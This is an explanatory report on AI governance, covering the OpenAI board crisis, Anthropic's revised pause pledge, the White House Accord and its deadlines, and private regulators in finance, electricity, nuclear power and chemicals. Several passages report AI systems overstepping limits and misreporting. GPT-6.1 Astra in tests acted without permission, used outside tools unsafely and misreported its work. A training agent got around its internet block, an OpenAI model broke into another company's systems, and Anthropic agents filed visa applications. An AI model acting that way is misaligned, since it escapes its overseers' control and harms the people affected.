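On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit board had clear legal authority to dismiss him. No shareholder could overrule the board, and Microsoft had no seat on it.

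OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but pressure from employees and Microsoft effectively reversed the decision within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The directors who had dismissed him then negotiated his return, and all of them except Adam D'Angelo left the board.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 was a case of a safety board losing to commercial interests. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers, but that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not a concern about product safety. The directors had also given the staff almost no explanation. The episode shows that a formal power to dismiss a chief executive may have little effect when the company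 depends on employees who can leave. Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty if its directors ever dismissed Dario Amodei, since six other founders and several thousand employees could object.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities, the clearest such commitment from any large developer. The company replaced that commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

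Kaplan explained the change to *Time* by arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead, and that a pause by one company would not help anyone. This is a serious argument, since a careful developer that stops may leave the field to careless ones. But the pledge was most valuable when it was hard to keep, and competition in 2026 was predictable.

The policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which required the board's approval. The board had to consult the trust before approving them but did not need its consent. The trust's appointees did not yet have a majority on the board, so the trust could not have blocked the rewrite through its directors either. The central promise could therefore be removed without the trust or the officer acting improperly.

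On the day of the listing, Amodei promised in a message that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Weeks earlier, thezvi had read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow the pace of development on its own. The new promise is hard to reconcile with that reading, and it sets no threshold that an outsider could check. But as a listed company, Anthropic now risks securities claims if it misleads investors about its safety practices.

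### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, and it sometimes misreported its work, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off, because the model was also less likely than its predecessors to give up on difficult tasks.

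The decision was costly and came before any known harm. Jain explained it, but neither report identifies who made it. Both the Safety and Security Committee and Altman had the power to halt the release. If the committee overruled managers who wanted to launch, the 2025 agreements worked. If the managers decided for themselves, the episode is evidence that they were cautious that autumn, and different managers could decide otherwise. OpenAI has not published the "bar" in a form that lets outsiders check whether the next model meets it.

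### How long an internal rule lasts

The main arguments for internal bodies are access and speed. Only OpenAI could have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for the faults that the company's own tests had found. On 20 September, when an agent in training got around the block on its internet access, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Even the 72-hour reporting deadline in Anthropic's draft bill would be far slower. Evaluators embedded in the companies would see more than outsiders do now, but they would still need someone with the authority to stop a run. An internal body can also act on suspicion, while a regulator usually needs evidence that will stand up in court.

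However, the company can rewrite the rule. Anthropic did so openly, and OpenAI wrote a weaker document beside the stronger one. But companies do need to be able to change their rules, because a pledge that nobody could amend would soon be obsolete or unworkable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework went so long without an update that it contained no safeguards for the critical model the company had built.

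It matters more whose consent a company needs to change these arrangements. Google can change the role of its councils by itself. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to drop the pause. OpenAI can revise its safety framework without asking anyone, but taking away the committee's power to halt a release would break its agreements with two states, which could sue. That power is the most durable part of any of these arrangements, and it should last as long as the two states' attorneys general, who are elected, are willing to defend it.

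An internal body's decisions do not bind competitors, so Kaplan's argument for dropping the pause applies to every internal rule that costs money. It would also apply if OpenAI's committee ever halted a model for a year. The board committees that the White House Accord calls for do not solve this problem, because a committee at xAI would still answer to a board that Musk controls.

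## Voluntary agreements between governments and AI companies

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because its competitors had made no such pledge. A government can try to remove that reason by asking several companies to make the same promise together. Governments have done this repeatedly since 2023, and the agreements look similar. The companies promise to test, secure and report on their models, and a president or minister announces the promise, but nobody has the power to punish a company that breaks it.

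Governments like voluntary agreements because they take weeks rather than years and need no legislative vote. Companies get some influence over the wording and perhaps a delay in legislation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies can try different ways of meeting the same goal, and that one agreement can cover countries with different legal systems. But a company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, or keep its promise without giving outsiders a way to check.

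### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The remaining commitments covered labeling AI-generated audio and images, publishing reports on models' abilities and limits, studying risks to society, and applying AI to problems such as climate change.

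The White House's July 2023 voluntary commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not apply to a company's next model if it was less powerful than GPT-4. In September, the White House changed this to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

Wang and her co-authors checked how well the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the commitments' own words, such as whether a company has a program for detecting employees who might steal its models. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

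The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of either 17 or 23 percent. The two figures differ only because the paper gives Palantir, a data analysis company, zero in one place and full marks in another. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment.

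The researchers gave credit only for what a company had disclosed, so a score of 53 percent does not mean that companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required disclosure, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights, since the details could help a thief. Some scores are also too generous. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but many companies got credit because they made no models of that kind. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with a child-safety organization, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

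The study also cannot separate the effect of the commitments from what the companies would have done anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored much higher than those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the agreement mostly recorded existing good practice.

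The study is most convincing about how the commitments were designed. The White House assigned nobody to check them, and the wording was so loose that two careful readers disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. Most of the promises were therefore too vague to count as standards. The study recommends that future commitments state what evidence would show success, fit each signatory's business, and require public proof.

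### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were more international than the Washington group and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Their promises were also easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to state the level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

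In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The deadline had some effect. Meta published its framework a week before the French summit, while xAI had only a draft ready and finished it in August. Several other signatories had published nothing when the summit opened. California later made part of the commitment law with SB 53, which requires large frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

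The promise companies made in Seoul not to develop a dangerous model was weaker than it sounded, because each company set its own limit and could change it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in cases where competitors are close behind, which is hard to reconcile with its Seoul commitments. The British and South Korean governments had obtained those commitments but had no way to hold the company to them.

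### Two bodies that could only advise

The Biden administration also created two bodies in which companies and officials worked together. Neither could bind anyone.

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board advised the Department of Homeland Security on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the board, and Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, named its 22 members in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the heads of an airline and an oil company, the governor of Maryland, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several leaders of civil rights groups. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, so neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Elon Musk had a seat.

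In November 2024 the department published the board's main product, a voluntary framework suggesting what cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, public agencies and civil society should each do to keep AI in critical infrastructure safe. In January 2025 the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, which ended the board about nine months after Mayorkas had announced it. Trump had revoked the underlying order on his first day in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The administration did not need Congress's consent to end the board because Congress had never created it by statute.

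The other body was a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in February 2024 under NIST's AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It started with more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Members signed a research agreement with NIST and joined working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and testing for dangerous capabilities. NIST intended to use their expertise to improve its guidance, which companies don't have to follow.

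Consortium membership was weak evidence that a company shared information. In the scoring study, all 16 signatories of the White House commitments got a point for joining a forum where companies could share information, because they belonged to the consortium. But the researchers could not establish that members discussed risks there, and they found no evidence that companies gave the government private information through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had separate agreements that let the AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

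The consortium continued under the new administration, but with a different purpose. In March 2025 NIST revised the members' agreement without giving them a vote, removing mentions of AI safety and fairness and giving priority to reducing "ideological bias".

### The executive order of June 2026

Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it and put nothing comparable in place for 17 months. His order of 2 June 2026 revived early government review, but made it voluntary and limited it to 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). This is unsurprising, since it let them cooperate without requiring them to.

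CAISI already tested frontier models for the government under voluntary agreements like those OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with its predecessor. The new order created a second voluntary way for the government to get access to models before release, and the National Security Agency, not CAISI, chooses which models are included, using its hacking benchmark. This makes sense if the main worry is cyberattack, but less sense for biological weapons or loss of control, because a model could be dangerous in those ways and still do poorly on a hacking test.

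On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules would not be public and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. Companies may have good reason to accept secrecy about a test of hacking ability, since publishing it would show attackers what to look for. But a small developer cannot prepare for requirements it has not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone meets them.

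### What the Accord says

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fits on one page. Trump signed it on 29 September, together with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and the chief executives of Google and Nvidia, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its "four layers of controls and audits":

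1. Each company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
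3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The last three layers all depend on the first, and the Accord does not specify how strong the first must be. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as intended. The clause on hacking is more demanding because it specifies a result. If a signatory's model again broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July, the signatory would have violated the clause even if its procedures looked good on paper.

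The Accord names no supervising agency and sets no penalty. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it also specifies no common auditor or testing method, so each company chooses its own. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) considers this an advantage, because licensed auditors and prescribed tests could slow companies down and become outdated. Cato also argues that audits may find faults before anyone gets hurt and help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. These benefits depend on thorough audits, and the Accord leaves that thoroughness to the companies that pay the auditors.

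Cato is more worried about the government's side of the agreement. Trump signed the Accord, but it sets out duties only for the companies. Signatories cannot tell from it who would decide how to respond to a failure, or whether the response would be a lawsuit, a fine or a sudden ban like the June order against Anthropic. Cato thinks this vagueness gives the executive branch wide room to punish companies with little justification. The Accord may therefore expose companies to government action without assuring the public that the government will act.

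The Accord has one clear advantage over the 2023 commitments, since it calls for an outsider to examine a company's controls and for directors to hear the results. Otherwise it repeats most of the faults that Wang and her colleagues found. Its term "robust" is no more precise than the 2023 wording. The same four layers apply to OpenAI and to Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips. No company has to publish evidence that it has kept its promise.

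The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This clause comes closest to creating a standards body, but the Accord gives the meetings no voting rules or staff and does not require a company to adopt what the others agree on. Smaller developers are not part of the meetings, although Cato expects that the results may eventually govern them too. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns.

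The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as falling short of support for legislation now. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg told reporters the Accord was "a start". At the same event, House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed the ideas in an earlier House report on AI as "rendered obsolete" by new technology. Several of the Accord's ideas appear in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that calls for strong internal risk management and independent evaluation.

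### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a committee of ten to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy on AI. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

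Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also belong to the Force, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Reports list David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as outside participants. They list no AI company as a member, whereas Biden's Homeland Security board included the heads of the laboratories. Trump said the Force would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reported.

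*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October. According to the media reports of the charter summarized in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force has 120 days to report to Trump on the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, or about 12 February if they run from mid-October. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

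The Force made demands before issuing its own report. In mid-October it told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton said on 17 October that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", and that developers are responsible when their products hack a website. After learning that Anthropic's agents had filed visa applications with the State Department, Clayton's team told the company to help those affected and fix the problem (MeriTalk, 2026). Clayton expects companies and the government to work out the details of oversight through dialogue, and has mentioned the risk management used by the SEC and the Federal Reserve as a model.

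Unlike the police officer in his comparison, the Force does not yet have an AI safety law to enforce. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it had no strategy backed by Congress. But its members run agencies with their own powers. Ferguson's FTC was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The Justice Department has also formed a task force to coordinate its AI cases and deal with Clayton's group, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. The department wants the task force to pursue unlawful uses of AI, including by companies, but also to advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". Members of the Force could therefore investigate a company that ignores Clayton, but they would still need to find a breach of existing law.

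### The dates set in December

On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories to discuss putting the Accord into practice. SpaceX attended for xAI. CNA carried the White House's statement afterwards, which gives dates for four steps:

| Step | Deadline | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
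| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Committed |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" |

Of the four steps, only the board meeting has the softer wording "will aim to", so a company that missed it could still claim to have kept its word. This is unfortunate because the meeting is the only step in which someone would judge whether the company had complied.

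The deadlines improve on the Accord because anyone can check whether a company has announced a process or hired an auditor by December 31, at least if the company names the auditor. They would also simplify the FTC's case if it ever treated a broken promise as deception. But the White House has not announced any penalty for missing the deadlines.

The steps are in an odd order, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for it to audit against. The board committee's review and the standards are due on the same day, so a committee that met earlier in January might have no finished standards to apply. Some companies also have less to do to meet the deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees on safety, while xAI's framework did not provide for an independent one.

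### Whether this is a joint body

The Accord and the Force do not yet amount to a joint body, but the December meeting came close because officials and companies agreed on what the companies would do and by when.

The companies will write the standards. The White House called them "internal", which suggests that each of the six companies will have its own minimum standards. Officials can press for stronger ones, but the standards do not need their approval. A company could adopt a minimum that it already meets, much as SB 53 lets a developer write a modest framework.

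The companies' internal teams and auditors paid by the companies will monitor compliance. Government gets information mainly by asking for it. If the Force recommends mandatory incident reporting and Congress agrees, companies would have to tell officials about breaches, but officials would still not check the controls themselves.

The board committees will judge whether their own companies have complied. If a committee finds a breach, it can tell management to fix it, but the Accord gives neither the other signatories nor the government a way to punish the company. The FTC, the Justice Department and the Commerce Department can act only under laws that the Accord did not change.

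A company could challenge an order or fine under those laws in court. The Accord has no appeals process of its own, and would need one mostly for outsiders. If a board committee decides weak controls are good enough, a customer, competitor or government official who disagrees has nobody to appeal to.

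## Private regulators in finance, electricity, nuclear power and chemicals

A US brokerage firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court. The White House Accord offers no such process. FINRA is also a private organization funded by its industry, but its power comes from compulsory membership and federal supervision. The private bodies that oversee electricity, nuclear power and chemicals have had different amounts of this support, and their records differ widely.

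### The path of a FINRA rule

When a company first sells shares to the public, the price often jumps on the first day, so brokers have a reason to keep the shares for themselves or their friends. FINRA's Rule 5130 forbids brokers to sell these shares to accounts that belong to brokers and certain other insiders. Rule 5131(b) bars them from using the shares to reward executives whose companies bring the brokers business. In 2026 FINRA amended both rules to exempt certain collective trust funds, pools of money that banks manage, mostly for retirement plans.

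Ideas for rules can come from firms, investors, the SEC or FINRA's own staff, according to FINRA's account of the process. The staff write a draft, economists estimate its effects, and advisory committees usually comment before it reaches the board. The board can then ask for public comments, normally for one to two months, or send the draft straight to the SEC. After a meeting on 10 and 11 December 2025, FINRA (2025) announced that its board had approved three proposals, one of which appears to have been the trust fund exemption.

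SEC staff check whether a proposal is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and may ask for changes. The SEC then publishes it, usually allows 21 days for comments, and generally has up to 240 days from publication to approve or reject it. The SEC approved the trust fund exemption on 2 October 2026, after FINRA amended part of it. The process seems to have taken almost ten months.

Many changes take effect faster because FINRA can file some rules for immediate effect, after which the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists ten documents issued between 18 September and 20 November 2026, seven of which concern rules that took effect immediately. Most of these were technical, such as a temporary pause in a trading fee.

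Suppose a broker then sells new shares to a fund that does not qualify for the exemption. FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years and the riskiest annually. Its examiners can demand records and testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. If they find a breach, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring charges. Most firms settle, but a firm that fights goes before a panel of a FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry. The panel can order a fine, a suspension, repayment to customers or expulsion.

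The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, whose members come from inside and outside the industry. It can then appeal to the SEC, which reviews the record independently and may reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it. The last step is normally a federal appeals court. Until recently, some expulsions could take effect before the SEC had reviewed them, so a firm could go out of business before its appeal was decided. In June 2025, after a firm had challenged this in court, FINRA filed a rule that puts specified expulsions on hold. The SEC (2025) published it as a "non-controversial" change, effective on filing.

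This work is slow and expensive. FINRA oversees some 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers with about 4,000 staff. It spends well over $1 billion a year, more than a hundred times CAISI's reported budget. Its fines came to nearly $90 million in 2023 and about $60 million in 2024, a small fraction of its spending. FINRA accounts for fine money separately from its operating budget and restricts its use, so staff have little financial reason to impose larger fines (FINRA 2026).

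### Why a broker cannot leave

A broker can't avoid FINRA's rules by joining a different association, because FINRA is the only general securities association that meets the Exchange Act's membership requirement. Until 1983 a broker could choose direct regulation by the SEC instead, but Congress abolished that option. FINRA also registers individual brokers and can bar them, so the managers of an expelled firm can't simply open another one.

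FINRA is also subject to SEC oversight. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the industry to regulate itself while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1938 Congress applied this idea to brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges, and they formed FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). The Cato Institute recounts that experience exposed gaps in the private regulators' work, and in 1975 Congress widened the SEC's power to review their disciplinary decisions and change their rules. Over time the SEC came to intervene fairly often.

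### The Nasdaq case

NASD failed badly in the 1990s despite compulsory membership and SEC supervision. It owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded on it. These dealers, called market makers, quoted one price at which they would buy a share and a higher one at which they would sell it, and they profited from the difference, known as the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so competition should often have reduced the spread to 12.5 cents.

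William Christie and Paul Schultz's *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) compared 100 of Nasdaq's most actively traded stocks in 1991 with 100 stocks of similar price and size on two other exchanges. Quotes on the other exchanges used all the eighths, but Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8) for 70 of the 100 stocks, including Apple. Using only even eighths made the smallest possible spread 25 cents, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them could pay $125 more than necessary.

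Trading volume and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, so Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding, though their data could not prove it. After newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994, dealers in several of the largest stocks began quoting odd eighths within a trading day or two. The spreads on Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft fell by nearly half.

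The SEC published the findings of its investigation in August 1996. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), it found that NASD had not adequately investigated breaches or enforced certain rules, and that market makers had undue influence over its regulatory work. Dealers had also pressured colleagues who broke the even-eighths convention, and NASD had known about the convention for years without acting effectively. NASD accepted 14 undertakings, including independent public representation in its governance and an independent internal audit function, and agreed to spend $100 million on better oversight. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors.

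The SEC had supervised NASD throughout, but two academics, Christie and Schultz, exposed the problem first by studying market quotes. They could do this because the market recorded every quote, whereas AI companies keep most of their test results private.

FINRA now wants to undo part of the 1996 settlement. It says its board has 12 seats for public members, ten for the industry and one for the chief executive. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry members would outnumber public ones by one or two. FINRA argues that NASD's 2006 sale of Nasdaq removed the conflict of interest behind the scandal, and that FINRA's professional staff control enforcement decisions. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee. The SEC set a 4 December deadline for comments.

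FINRA may be right about Nasdaq, but brokers have an interest in lenient rules whoever owns the exchange. At least FINRA must make its case in public and get the SEC's consent.

### Electricity standards before and after 2005

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has written rules for the power grid both with and without legal force, so its history is useful for comparing the two. The electricity industry founded it in 1968 after a large blackout in the northeastern United States, and its standards were voluntary for nearly four decades. On 14 August 2003, a much larger blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where power lines sagged into overgrown trees and alarm software at a utility, FirstEnergy, failed without its operators noticing. A joint US and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had violated several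 of NERC's standards, but nobody could fine it for that. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory.

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one private organization to write mandatory reliability standards for the electric grid. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. They apply to all owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid, so a company cannot avoid them by leaving NERC.

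Industry experts still draft the standards. NERC publishes each draft for comment and then holds a ballot among people registered in one of ten groups, including transmission owners, large customers and regulators. At least three-quarters of those who sign up for a ballot must take part, and a draft needs two-thirds of the vote, weighted by group so that the most numerous kind of company can't outvote everyone else. If the draft passes, NERC's board adopts it and sends it to FERC.

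FERC can approve a standard or send it back. It must give weight to NERC's technical expertise and cannot rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The following March FERC ordered NERC to submit a standard on physical security within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November 2014.

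An industry ballot can also defeat a rule that the regulator has ordered. This happened with a standard on grid equipment ratings, and in 2010 FERC made NERC change its procedures. NERC's board can now adopt a standard that FERC has ordered, after further consultation, even if the voters reject it.

Regional organizations check compliance and propose penalties, which NERC reports to FERC. A company can ask FERC to review a penalty and then go to court. The maximum penalty rises with inflation, and the 2025 adjustment set it at $1,584,648 per violation per day. A breach that lasted 30 days could cost $47.5 million, far more than the $1 million per violation allowed under California's SB 53. Actual penalties are usually much smaller. In 2019 NERC reported one of its largest settlements, $10 million for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards.

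The grid has not had another blackout like the one in 2003, though better equipment and operator training also contributed. The February 2021 failure in Texas is better evidence of the value of binding rules. After a cold spell froze power plants in the region in 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation. NERC published a guideline but did not use its power to make the advice binding. In 2021 many plants froze again, more than 4.5 million people lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather requirements that August.

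### Peer review in nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has never had NERC's legal powers. The US nuclear industry founded it in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The companies feared that another accident at any plant would destroy public support for all of them, including those with good safety records.

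INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it has presented them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, where the heads of badly run plants have to face their peers.

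A poor rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can have financial consequences as well as embarrass a plant's operator. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a plant down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years, and in early 1988 it wrote to the owner's directors. The company's two top executives left soon afterward.

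In the main study of INPO, published in 1994, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and stronger companies bought many of the weaker plants. INPO did not prevent corrosion from eating a football-sized hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and NRC inspectors also missed the damage before workers found it in 2002.

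*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), by a member of INPO's advisory board, argues that the institute succeeded because it focused on learning about risks and left punishment to others. Engineers may speak more freely to a visitor who can't fine them. The article proposes a similar system of expert peer review for AI companies, but warns that the government seems to have lost its ability to intervene credibly. That would remove the threat that made INPO's members cooperate. The June order against Anthropic suggests that officials can still act quickly, though a good rating from its peers would probably not have protected the company.

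### Self-regulation without sanctions in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried something similar with much less pressure behind it. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

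Under the practices, companies had to run certain kinds of programs but did not have to achieve particular results. Members had to reduce waste, for example, but each chose its own target, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year a company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no members for falling short.

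*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program reduced pollution. The study used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that factories must report, to follow 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 of the program's member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because these firms were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

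Total emissions alone would have been a poor measure, so King and Lenox made two adjustments. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated normal yearly emissions for a plant of each size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. They measured improvement as the yearly change in the firm's score, and also looked at the change in total emissions.

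In 1990 the members polluted more than comparable non-members, possibly because heavy polluters had the most to gain from joining. In the main analysis, members then improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter version that controlled for fixed differences between firms. The study is therefore good evidence that the program did not speed up members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it.

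The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50 percent over the period. Emissions fell faster after the program began, but mainly among companies that had not joined. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to non-members. Other explanations are possible, including that members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. The data leave out worker accidents and emergency planning, which the program covered.

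Economists would call the first problem adverse selection, since poor performers can join to improve their image. They would call the second moral hazard, since members can formally adopt a standard without doing the work it requires. Membership might also have helped a polluter in court, as evidence that it had followed industry custom.

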